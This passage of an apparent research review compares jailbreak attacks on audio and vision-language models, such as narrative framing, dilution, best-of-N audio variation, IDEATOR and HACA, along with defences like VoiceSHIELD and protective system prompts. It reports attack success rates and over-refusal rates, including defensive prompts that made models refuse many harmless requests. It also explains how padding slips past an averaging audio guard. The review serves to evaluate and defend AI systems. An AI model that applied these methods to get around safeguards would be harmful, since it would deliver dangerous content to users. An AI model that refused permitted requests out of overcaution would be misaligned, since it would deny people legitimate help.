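| Average of the six rows | 0.245 | 0.165 | 0.064 | |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 | |

Success rates differed widely between models. Two Voxtral models, made by Mistral, account for 120 of the 176 successes with literal jailbreaks. On the other eight models, literal jailbreaks worked only slightly more often than plain speech (7.0% versus 5.8%). Shen and colleagues got a similar result when they read old text jailbreaks to GPT-4o.

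On one model, Audio Flamingo 3, the disguises made attacks less successful. Plain speech succeeded 22% of the time, while the three rewritten versions succeeded only 5% to 7% of the time. The rewritten recordings averaged 23 to 26 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the plain ones, and the extra length may have made the request harder for the model to follow.

### Comparison with the Flanking Attack

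Feng and colleagues cite the Flanking Attack as an example of both narrative framing and content dilution, but the two studies are too different for the newer results of 0.376 and 0.165 to refute the original 0.81. The Flanking Attack targeted Google's Gemini, while none of the ten open models in the 2026 study comes from Google. The 2026 study tested framing and dilution only separately. It also used audio alone, whereas the Flanking Attack seems to have mixed text and speech. The newer judge was probably stricter about vague answers, too.

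The new results don't confirm the 0.81 either. Narrative framing alone succeeded on 86% of requests with Voxtral-Small and 9% with MOSS-Audio-4B. Given that variation, a rate of 0.81 on one model is quite believable, but it is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

The study is more useful for judging how well harmless padding works without a fiction, which the Gemini experiment left open. Across the ten models, dilution alone raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points over plain speech, and framing alone by about 30. If Gemini resembled the average of these models, flanking without the fiction would have had fairly little effect. But Gemini may have differed from the average, and on Voxtral-Mini dilution alone reached a success rate of 0.45.

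### Twenty tries

The best-of-20 attacks are based on a method that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced for text, images and sound. Software randomly changes a request, sends it, and checks the answer with a judge, repeating until an attempt succeeds or it has used all $N$ tries. The changes keep the request recognisable, and for sound they included different speeds, pitches and background noises.

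The attack succeeded on 59% of 159 spoken requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% with GPT-4o's Realtime API for spoken conversation, using up to 7,200 tries per request. A person checked every answer that the judge flagged.

The success rate rose more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance on each try. Hughes and colleagues describe the rise with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

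Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times as many tries would roughly halve the left-hand side, raising a 25% success rate to about 50%. Another tenfold increase would raise it to about 71%. One would expect a slow rise like this if the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. The formula also helps with planning tests. When fitted to the first 1,000 tries, it predicted the audio results at 7,200 tries with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

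After 500 tries on GPT-4o, varying the recording had worked on three times as many requests as repeating it unchanged. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it had worked on 4.75 times as many. But the successful prompts produced harmful answers only about 20% of the time when the team sent them again.

#### Where the successes fall

In the 2026 study, plain speech succeeded 7.1% of the time. Twenty independent tries at that rate would give

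$$1-(1-0.071)^{20}\approx 0.77$$

The varied speaking styles reached only 0.458, partly because the models differ so much. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging the results gives 0.51.

| Model | Plain speech | 20 independent tries, predicted | Best of 20 speaking styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
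| MiDashengLM-7B | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.071 | 0.51 | 0.458 |

The top five models all complied with far fewer requests than predicted. Audio Flamingo 3 was predicted to comply with nearly every request but did not comply with 45 of them, so the successful attacks on it must be concentrated on certain requests.

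Four of the other five did worse on safety than predicted, but this is weak evidence that the new speaking styles were more effective than plain speech. A true success rate of 3% per try would be enough to reach 0.46 in 20 tries, and a model with that rate could easily show no successes, or only one or two, in 100 plain requests. The styles may be no more effective than plain speech on average and still succeed because only one of the 20 has to work. Hughes and colleagues similarly attribute the success of their own attack to the added variety rather than to any particular change.

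Repeating the same recording can't explain the rise from 0.071 to 0.458, because Feng and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which should produce the same answer each time. False alarms from the judge probably don't explain it either. A judge that mistook 1% of failures for successes would report a success on about 18% of requests after 20 tries each, but with processed sound, the judge found a success on only one of Qwen3-Omni's 100 requests.

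#### Mostly a test of translation

The name "speaking style" is slightly misleading, because this attack varied the language as well as the accent, emotion, age, gender and speed of the voice. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and the other 86% were translations into nine languages.

Language probably made a difference. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmful requests without jailbreaks, which 52 researchers had prepared in five languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the English requests and 10.0% of those in other languages. Processed sound better indicates what changes in sound alone can do, because it kept the original English words. Its rate was 0.223, about half the rate for speaking style.

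The comparison between attacks also depends on the number of tries. Narrative framing reached 0.376 with one fiction per request. Twenty different fictions might well have beaten 0.458, but the study did not test this.

### What the attacks cost in time

Varying the speaking style took about 75 seconds per request, six times as long as narrative framing. More than half of that time was speech synthesis, which an attacker can do in advance.

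Dividing the time per request by the success rate gives the average time per successful answer. This is 32 seconds for narrative framing, 47 for plain speech, 61 for literal jailbreaks, 68 for dilution, 163 for varied speaking styles and 262 for processed sound. By this measure, someone who wanted harmful answers of any kind would get them faster by asking plainly than by using a literal jailbreak or dilution.

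For someone who wants the answer to one particular question, an attack that takes over a minute is still fast enough if plain speech and a single fictional framing have both failed. Feng and colleagues therefore treat narrative framing as the practical threat and varied speaking styles as a worst-case test. The exact times depend on their hardware and software.

### An input guard

One of the two defences was VoiceSHIELD, a small audio classifier that blocks the recordings it flags before they reach the model. It almost eliminated literal jailbreaks and more than halved the success of narrative framing. It made very little difference against dilution and varied speaking styles.

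The guard's developers had reported far better results. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. In the comparison of ten models, adding the guard raised refusals of harmless requests by 9 to 17 percentage points. Because the guard judges the recording and not the model, it must have blocked roughly 15 of the 100 harmless requests, a false-alarm rate about a hundred times the one its developers reported.

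The likely explanation is the choice of test material. The safe clips in the developers' data were requests for things like the weather, a timer or a joke. JailbreakBench's harmless requests often touch on sensitive subjects, such as drugs or fraud, so they are much easier to confuse with harmful ones. A guard that works very well for a kitchen timer might still flag legitimate requests from a novelist or a nurse.

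The malicious clips also differed. Most were attempts to take over a voice system, for example by posing as an administrator or asking for a password. Literal jailbreaks resemble these, which may be why the guard detected them so easily. All the training clips were in English, so the guard predictably did poorly on speaking styles that were mostly translations.

Dilution exposes a weakness in the design. The guard converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and then averages them over the whole recording:

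$$h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

The classifier receives only the average, $h$, so a harmful sentence that takes up a fifth of the recording contributes a fifth of the average. Ranjan and colleagues chose averaging partly because it emphasises what stays constant throughout a clip and plays down brief events. That is sensible for sounds such as a cough, but it also plays down a harmful request diluted with harmless material. An obvious alternative is to score each part of a recording separately, though more scores would also mean more chances of a false alarm.

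### A defensive prompt

The other defence was a system prompt, standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. It instructed the models to answer harmless requests normally, including educational and fictional ones, and to refuse requests for harmful guidance. Average attack success fell to 0.064, much lower than with the guard, but the models refused 46% of the harmless requests they had been explicitly instructed to answer.

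The guard and the prompt each cut average attack success by about 0.6 percentage points for every point they added to refusals of harmless requests, although Feng and colleagues describe the guard as more precise. The guard cut attack success by 8.0 points and added 13.6 points of refusals, while the prompt cut it by 18.1 and added 29.0. This calculation weights every attack equally, but a company mainly worried about literal jailbreaks would have good reason to prefer the guard.

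The prompt's effect varied widely between models. With MiDashengLM, it reduced average attack success from 0.320 to 0.107, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. With Voxtral-Small, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%, and the success rate of dilution attacks increased from 0.39 to 0.50. Voxtral has no separate place for a system prompt, so the researchers put the instructions at the start of the user's message, which may have contributed to these results. A developer would need to test such a prompt on their own model before relying on it.

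Even without a defence, some models achieve safety by refusing many requests, including harmless ones. MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average attack success, 0.053, but refused 56% of harmless requests, while Voxtral-Small, the most vulnerable model, refused 1% of them.

Neither defence made the models noticeably slower. The guard took 0.136 seconds per recording and saved time on blocked requests because the model didn't have to answer them. Answers appeared faster with the defensive prompt, at 4.5 seconds instead of 6.3, but this comparison covers only requests that all ten models answered, of which there were 23 without a defence and two with the prompt.

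The study didn't test the guard and the prompt together. It also left out attacks that build up over several turns and attackers who adapt to a defence. All of the speech was synthetic, and none of the models was a commercial voice product. The refusal rate measures only whether a model answered a harmless request, not whether the answer was any good.

### Does the voice itself matter?

Because every model received only audio, the comparison can't show whether a spoken attack works better than a typed one. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Alignment Curse*. They developed text jailbreaks for 100 requests and gave them to five models, first as text and then as synthetic speech. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how specific and convincing a harmful answer is.

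| Prompt | Typed, average of five models | Spoken, average of five models | Typed, GPT-4o audio | Spoken, GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Automatically discovered strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Rewriting that relies on formatting (ReNeLLM) | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

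All three jailbreaks were weaker on average when spoken than when typed. The one that relies on formatting lost the most relative to its typed score, presumably because much of the formatting disappears when a synthesiser reads it aloud. Spoken persuasion still scored higher on average than any of the four attacks in the test that other researchers had designed for audio.

One of those four was the voice attack by Shen and colleagues. It got a response other than a refusal from a 2025 audio version of GPT-4o only 26% of the time, compared with 27% for plain spoken requests. The attack's narrative framing apparently no longer helped on that model.

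#### Why text jailbreaks carry over

The paper's title refers to the alignment of sound with text inside a model, so that a spoken sentence produces nearly the same internal state as a typed one. This is good for understanding speech, but it also lets text jailbreaks through. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how different the results can be. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the internal states for speech and text, a measure that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Then

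$$\left|P_{\text{speech}}(\text{unsafe})-P_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\right|\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

For persuasion prompts on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02, which means the text and speech scores can differ by at most 0.10. The measured scores were 0.84 for text and 0.75 for speech. For the jailbreak that relies on formatting, the estimated divergence was 3.33, which gives a bound of about 1.29. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the difference in that case.

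The bound applies equally to good behaviour. A model that refuses a typed request should also refuse the spoken version if it treats the two almost identically. The results for plain requests in the table fit this, as does Foo and Lee's finding that refusal of speech depends mostly on the text model. Whether "curse" is the right word depends on how safe the text model was to begin with.

#### Tone of voice

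A voice can also carry emotion and authority, which text cannot convey in the same way. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, took a text jailbreak that uses nested stories and had a synthesiser read it in a neutral voice and in five expressive styles, such as authoritative or friendly. These are the success rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Typed | Neutral voice (two reported figures) | Best of five styles |
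|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4% | 48.1% and 48.6% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2% | 84.0% and 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9% | 56.2% and 80.3% | 84.6% |

The paper gives two different neutral-voice rates for each model without explaining why. For Gemini, one is above the typed rate and the other below it, so a neutral voice seems to have made little difference on these requests.

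Picking the best of five styles after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the effect of style. That can't explain the whole increase on GPT-4o, because all five styles beat typed text on all three sets of requests. For Gemini on AdvBench, the gain is only 2.5 percentage points even with the best style.

Speech lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni, but not by making the model safer. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped far too early, repeated itself endlessly, or did both. A version that could finish its answers might be easier to attack by voice.

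Tone of voice had very little effect on the success of undisguised requests. Switching from a neutral to an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. The Gemini increase amounts to about four more successes in 300 requests, though Yu and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of up to 30%. They also tested human voices on GPT-4o with 20 AdvBench prompts, where an authoritative voice succeeded on 11, typed text on 10 and a plain voice on 9. These differences are too small to support a conclusion.

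*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a clearer effect by changing only the delivery of the words. On GPT-4o, its attack succeeded in 15 of 95 cases (about 16%), while control recordings with the same transcript succeeded 1.5% to 2.1% of the time. In a small test, three human speakers each recorded 20 prompts in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings succeeded. Playing recordings through the air instead of sending them as files lowered the success rate.

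In *RedVox*, attaching a recording of silence or noise, with no speech, to a typed request raised the share of unsafe or borderline answers in most of the open models, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral. Tone of voice can't explain the increase. The result suggests that safety training on text alone leaves some models less reliable whenever the input takes another form.

Together, the studies give little reason to think that speech is generally more dangerous than text. Reading a jailbreak aloud in a neutral voice often weakens it, but an expressive delivery can restore some or all of its strength on certain models.

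### Current voice products

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are 2024 models, and newer commercial systems do well on ordinary harmful requests. Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-Realtime-2 and two Gemini 3.1 models, and none of these three gave unsafe answers more than 3.1% of the time. GPT-Realtime-2 was the safest of the eight, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. If it heard requests more accurately, some of those answers could become harmful. The test doesn't cover conversations held entirely by voice, because people spoke the harmful content but typed a short follow-up question.

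OpenAI uses recordings from real conversations to compare the safety of GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT's current voice feature, with that of Advanced Voice Mode. It built the tests around cases that the older models had handled poorly, so any new model with different weaknesses would tend to look better. The scores do not estimate how often attacks succeed.

Attacks spread over several turns are a tougher challenge for current products. The technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) gives results for 200 attack conversations in English and 200 in Chinese:

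| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 63.5% | 80.5% |
| SeedDuplex 1.2.6.1 | 89.5% | 91.5% |

So a model that rarely answers an ordinary harmful request can still comply in almost a third of persistent English conversations, although the two studies used different requests and judges. The improvement from Qwen 3.0 to 3.1 shows that developers can greatly reduce the problem in one release.

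Qwen's developers designed this test, so the new model may have an advantage on the kinds of attacks they had in mind while training it. Its lead over GPT-Realtime-2 disappeared when five human testers adapted their attacks to the models' replies. In 50 conversations, the automatic judge found safety failures in four with Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime and two with GPT-Realtime-2, a difference too small to rank them.

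## Image-and-text attacks written by other models

In the 2026 audio comparison, a language model rewrote each request once, following a strategy that people had chosen. IDEATOR, by contrast, is an automated attack on models that read images. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again without human involvement.

### How IDEATOR works

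*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an attacking model a forbidden request to disguise. In each round, the attacking model writes a text prompt and a description of a picture. Stable Diffusion generates the picture, and the target model receives it together with the text. From the second round on, the attacking model also receives the previous picture and the target's reply, and writes a short analysis of what went wrong. Each round is a new conversation for the target, so it has no record of earlier attempts.

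IDEATOR used MiniGPT-4 as both attacker and target on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. It could make up to 21 attempts per request, with up to seven fresh starts and up to three attempts per start. It succeeded on 94 of the 100 requests, and successful attacks took 5.34 queries on average. Human reviewers counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, relevant and actionable.

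The team also ran the attack from MM-SafetyBench, a public set of harmful questions with matching pictures, and it had a 66% success rate. The best attack with full access to MiniGPT-4's internals reached 94%, the same as IDEATOR, which didn't have that access.

### How much comes from trying again

MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, complying with 35% of the requests even without an attack. IDEATOR's first attempt raised that to only 45%, and further attempts raised it to 94%.

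| Attempts per start | 1 start | 3 starts | 5 starts | 7 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

If every request had a 45% chance of success each time, seven fresh starts would succeed on

$$1-(1-0.45)^7\approx 0.98$$

of the requests. The actual figure was 85%, so some requests must be much harder than others. The supplement to *IDEATOR* uses the same kind of formula to estimate the combined success of different types of attack, on the assumption that they succeed or fail independently. These results suggest that the assumption is too optimistic.

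The table also gives little sign that revising a failed prompt in light of the target's reply works better than writing a new one. One start with two revisions succeeded on 68 of the 100 requests, while three fresh starts succeeded on 64. But seven fresh starts succeeded on 85, while three starts with two revisions each succeeded on 80 despite making nine attempts. With only 100 requests, differences this small could be luck.

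The 35% for plain requests presumably comes from asking once, so it isn't a fair baseline for an attack with 21 attempts.

### What people still decided

People chose the requests, wrote the attacking model's instructions and set the rule for what counted as a success. The instructions may have mattered a lot, since Feffer and colleagues found that changing only the instructions can change the success rate of text attacks. The instructions here included an example in which the attacking model responds to a refusal by switching to role-play, so the idea of using fiction came at least partly from the researchers.

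The researchers also had to pick an attacking model that would write jailbreaks. Wang, Li and colleagues describe a trade-off, because the most capable models tend to have stronger safety training.

HACA, an automated attack from the Chinese company ByteDance, relies even more clearly on human ideas. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 30 strategies from published research and had software choose and combine them for each request. They report an average success rate of 95.48% across five models, counting a request as a success if the attack worked within ten queries.

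### Does the picture matter?

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested the texts and pictures in their attack separately on MiniGPT-4. The texts alone succeeded on 86% of requests, the pictures alone on 85%, and both together on 94%. The texts did worse on requests about crime, which the underlying language model had probably learned to refuse, while the pictures did worse on hate speech and self-harm.

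HACA's results on GPT-5 look very different. On 50 requests about illegal activities, its texts alone succeeded 94% of the time and its pictures alone 24%. But the picture-only version still included the original harmful request as text, and Zhao, Zhou and colleagues think an outside filter caught it. The 24% is therefore weak evidence of how well a picture would work with harmless text.

A picture can also make an attack harder for the target to understand. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tested attacks that present a request as a riddle, in a visual and a text version:

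| Response | Claude Haiku 4.5, text | Claude Haiku 4.5, picture | Qwen3-VL-235B, text | Qwen3-VL-235B, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 37.9% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Misunderstood | 37.1% | 67.8% | 38.1% | 70.4% |
| Partly complied | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Complied | 22.2% | 5.4% | 33.8% | 16.7% |

Both models refused the visual riddles less often than the written ones, but also complied less often, because they usually failed to work out what the visual riddles meant. Models could comply more often as they get better at reading pictures.

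### Transfer to other models

The IDEATOR team sent the prompts it had made for MiniGPT-4 to three other models:

| Model | No attack | MM-SafetyBench | IDEATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7% | 46% | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 29% | 88% |
| Chameleon | 16% | 22% | 75% |

These models rarely complied with a plain request, so the disguise raised compliance much more here than the first attempt did on MiniGPT-4. The compliance rate was highest on InstructBLIP, which, like MiniGPT-4, uses the language model Vicuna. But a shared language model can't fully explain the results, because the LLaVA version used Llama 2 and Chameleon has a completely different design.

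The paper doesn't report how many prompts per request each new model received. If the team sent every prompt, these are also best-of-many rates.

IDEATOR's prompts probably transfer well because any model that can read the text and recognise the picture can interpret them. Other attacks make tiny changes to an image's pixels, calculated from one model's internals, and these images often fail on other models.

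In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made pixel changes transfer better between models. They trained small models to predict whether a target would refuse an image and, if not, whether its answer would be harmful. Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B with these predictors succeeded 74.6% of the time on that model, 70.0% on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma 3 12B. Removing either predictor lowered the success rate by 15 to 31 percentage points on InternVL and Gemma but didn't lower it on Qwen. Training the predictors requires earlier responses from each target, so this kind of transfer still needs some contact with the target.

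They also made a single image meant to work with many different requests. They tested it on 40 requests they had not used to make it, and it succeeded on an average of 34 with Qwen and 22 with InternVL.

### Results on newer commercial models

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues reran IDEATOR to compare it with HACA, on 350 requests with a limit of ten queries. It succeeded on 64.6% of requests to GPT-5 and 74.6% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 7.7% and 14.6% for a basic version with no jailbreak strategy. These were new attacks on each model, so the results don't measure transfer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the IDEATOR prompts and graded the answers, and a model's grading may be looser than that of the people who graded the original test.

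Zhang and colleagues produced the most recent results in tests between 16 September and 20 October 2026. They made images on Qwen3-VL-8B and sent them to two commercial models, using the questions in MM-SafetyBench. For comparison, they also tested FigStep, an older method that writes the request inside an image.

| Target | FigStep | Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 17.25% | 41.94% |
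| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.71% | 47.05% |

These are averages over 13 categories and five runs. Some of the categories, such as legal opinion and financial advice, cover questions many people would consider harmless. Without these two and the health, government decisions and political lobbying categories, the averages are 42.7% for GPT-5.6 and 43.6% for Gemini, so mild questions don't explain the results. The rates were lower for illegal activity, at 20.6% and 29.9%.

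The study reports no rate for plain requests to these two models, so it isn't clear how often they would have answered without the images. GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model, and the study used GPT-6 as the judge. In OpenAI's own tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 41.94% may be too high for OpenAI's newer models.

### A benchmark made from successful attacks

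Wang, Li and colleagues used IDEATOR to build a fixed test called VLJailbreakBench. Gemini wrote 20 harmful requests for each of 46 subcategories, based on a list of risks the team drew up with experts in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4o and Llama 3 removed four harmless requests, which left 916.

The benchmark has two parts. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 wrote attacks on LLaVA-1.5, and the team kept one successful prompt per request. For the harder challenge set, Gemini models wrote attacks on GPT-4o mini, and the team aimed to keep three per request. The benchmark has 3,654 prompts, ten fewer than four for each of the 916 requests, so a few requests presumably had fewer than three successful prompts in the challenge set.

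The team then tested 11 models, using the latest versions of the commercial ones as of February 2025:

| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85% | 72.21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63% | 71.44% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.07% | 68.70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.53% | 64.94% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% |
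| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14.85% | 50.22% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 7.97% | 47.95% |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both sets, but the ranking of the other models depended heavily on the set. MiniGPT-v2 complied more than twice as often as GPT-4o mini on the base set but less often on the challenge set.

This is partly because the team chose only prompts that had already worked on GPT-4o mini, which makes the challenge set harder on that model than on the others. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4o mini is the least safe of the 11 models.

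GPT-4o mini's result also indicates how repeatable the attacks are. Every prompt had already worked on it once, but in the new test they worked only 72% of the time. The drop could be due to random variation in the answers, a difference in judging or an update to the model. Even so, 72% is far higher than the roughly 20% that Hughes and colleagues found when they sent successful best-of-*N* prompts again.

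Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped to write the challenge set, was one of the 11 models tested, and judged every model's answers, including its own. The MiniGPT-4 experiment avoided this problem by using manual review, but doing the same here would have meant reading about 40,000 answers, one from each model for each prompt.

### What a fixed set loses

A fixed set of prompts takes little compute to use and gives every model the same test. Once it is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or not. A model might then learn to refuse those particular prompts and still comply with new ones. IDEATOR can write a different attack when a model refuses, but the benchmark contains only prompts that worked on two older models.

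VLGuard, a version of LLaVA with extra safety training, can look quite safe if it is tested only with older prompts. In tests by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, the older FigStep attack succeeded on 7.7% of requests to VLGuard, and the newer IDEATOR attack on 61.4%.

There is a similar difference on MM-SafetyBench. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives an attack success rate of 22.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues got 24.6% with the benchmark's own attack method and 84.0% with new images they made for that model. The new images had a big advantage because the researchers could use Qwen's internals to make them. Neither study shows that Qwen's developers trained on the benchmark, so the stronger attack may account for the whole difference. Either way, a 22% rate on a fixed set is a poor guide to how a model will handle a new attack.

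Keeping some of the prompts private would help detect whether a developer had trained a model on the published ones. Suppose a new version of a model lowers the success rate from 46% to 5% on the published prompts, but only to 40% on similar private ones. Most of the improvement would be limited to prompts the developer could have seen.

Another option is to run the attack again on each new model. This tailors the prompts to the model being tested, but each model is then tested on different prompts, and the result depends on how capable the attacking model is. The attacking model can also overfit to the requests used in training. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), which trains a model to write image-and-text jailbreaks, uses separate requests for training and for its 1,680-question test.

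### Simple transformations

Software can also attack a model without inventing a new disguise for each request. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) used simple transformations, such as moving words from the request into a picture or changing the sound of a recording. They report in the abstract that, after such changes, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against models that had almost no failures in text. This is true of only some of the models and requests they tested.

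For images, rates reached 75% or more only with Meta's two Llama 4 models, and only on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the highest was 89%. On general harmful requests, the Llama 4 models' highest rate was 40.8%. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V peaked at 17% to 24%, even on the weapons requests. Elsewhere, however, the paper says the attacks exceeded 70% on weapons requests "across all models". It also gives a range of image results for Gemini, which it doesn't list among the models in the image tests.

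Altered recordings of weapons requests succeeded 75% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on an audio version of GPT-4o. Unaltered recordings of these requests succeeded 25% of the time on the same version of GPT-4o and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the alterations succeeded less than 10% of the time on general harmful requests.

The contrast with text is less certain for audio than for images, because Kumar and colleagues describe a text test only for the image-reading models. GPT-4o's 0% score in text therefore seems to come from a different version of the model than its 74% in audio, and Gemini has no such text score.

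In the same study, GPT-4.1 judged 305 of 760 attempts against Llama 4 Scout successful. In 155 of these, Llama gave instructions along with a warning, and in another 13 it moralised while complying. So more than half of the successful attacks showed a gap between what the model said and what it did, with answers that expressed some concern but still complied, much like Gemini's answers with disclaimers in the Flanking Attack study. A warning doesn't prove that Llama would have classed the request as a violation, but it suggests that Llama detected a problem with many of these requests.

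### Defences for images and video

The supplement to *IDEATOR* reports a small test of AdaShield-S, a defence that adds protective instructions to the prompt. The table shows attack success rates before and after adding it:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 69% → 37% | 44% → 6% | 11% → 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 66% → 37% | 46% → 5% | 29% → 27% |
| IDEATOR | 94% → 84% | 82% → 73% | 88% → 87% |

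How well the AdaShield-S defence works evidently depends on the target model as well as the attack. On LLaVA, it worked well against the two older attacks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which rely on recognisable arrangements of text and images. It did little against IDEATOR, whose prompts vary much more. On InstructBLIP, it made almost no difference to IDEATOR or MM-SafetyBench, and FigStep's success rate rose slightly.

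A defence for video had a similar weakness. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, first built an attack in which a language model rewrites a request in several ways and software turns the versions into frames of text. It succeeded between 30.0% and 44.1% of the time on five models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then wrote a system prompt that tells the model to examine videos closely, and compared it with an older one meant for text in images:

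| Attack | No defence | Image-focused prompt | Video-focused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, single image | 24.3% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| FigStep, same image repeated as video | 25.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| New video attack | 38.8% | 35.6% | 26.3% |

The video-focused prompt stopped nearly all of the simple attacks but only about a third of the new attack's successes. It still worked clearly better than the image-focused prompt.

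The results from Wang, He and colleagues only partly support their claim that models are more vulnerable to video than to still images. The team turned six kinds of image prompt into videos by repeating the same frame. Averaged over the five models, the success rate rose for three kinds and fell for the other three. The largest change was for FigStep, from 25.9% to 28.6%. Their new attack reached 36.4%, but it also used different wording and varied frames, so video alone can't account for the whole increase.

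Neither defence test measured refusals of harmless requests. This omission is serious because the defensive prompt in the 2026 audio comparison made such refusals much more common. A prompt that makes a model treat text in videos as a possible attack could also make it mishandle lecture slides or subtitles.

Companies can also place a filter outside the model. To test such filters, *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the filter and the judge rates the answer as harmful enough. This rule makes sense for a product because a harmful answer does little damage if it never reaches the user.

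Kumar and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's safety assessment of a recording matches its assessment of the transcript. A mismatch could reveal an attack that alters the sound. The check wouldn't help against an attack disguised through its wording, because the transcript would contain the same words. They had not yet measured how well the check works, and warn that it could multiply the cost of running a model.

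## Prompts written by people compared with automated attacks

Software wrote IDEATOR's attacks, but in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), of the data company Appen, used people to write the prompts and judge the answers. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts asking for help with crimes, disinformation or unethical behaviour. The prompts came in pairs that used the same strategy, one with text only and the other combining text with an image.

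The team sent all 726 prompts to four models in 2025, and later to a successor of each. Raters gave the resulting 5,808 answers a total of 82,256 harm scores. The raters did not know which model had written an answer or whether the prompt had included an image.

### Which rates to trust

Even the newer models fairly often gave responses rated harmful when attacked with hand-written prompts. The attack success rate on GPT-5 was 27.4% with images and 26.2% with text alone. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 19% with images and 20% with text alone.

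The paper contradicts itself on the older models. Ford and colleagues write that text prompts worked better in the first phase, but the rates in their main text are higher for image prompts on GPT-4o (6.7%, against 4.3% for text), Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. An appendix gives very different rates for GPT-4o, 9% with images and 30% with text.

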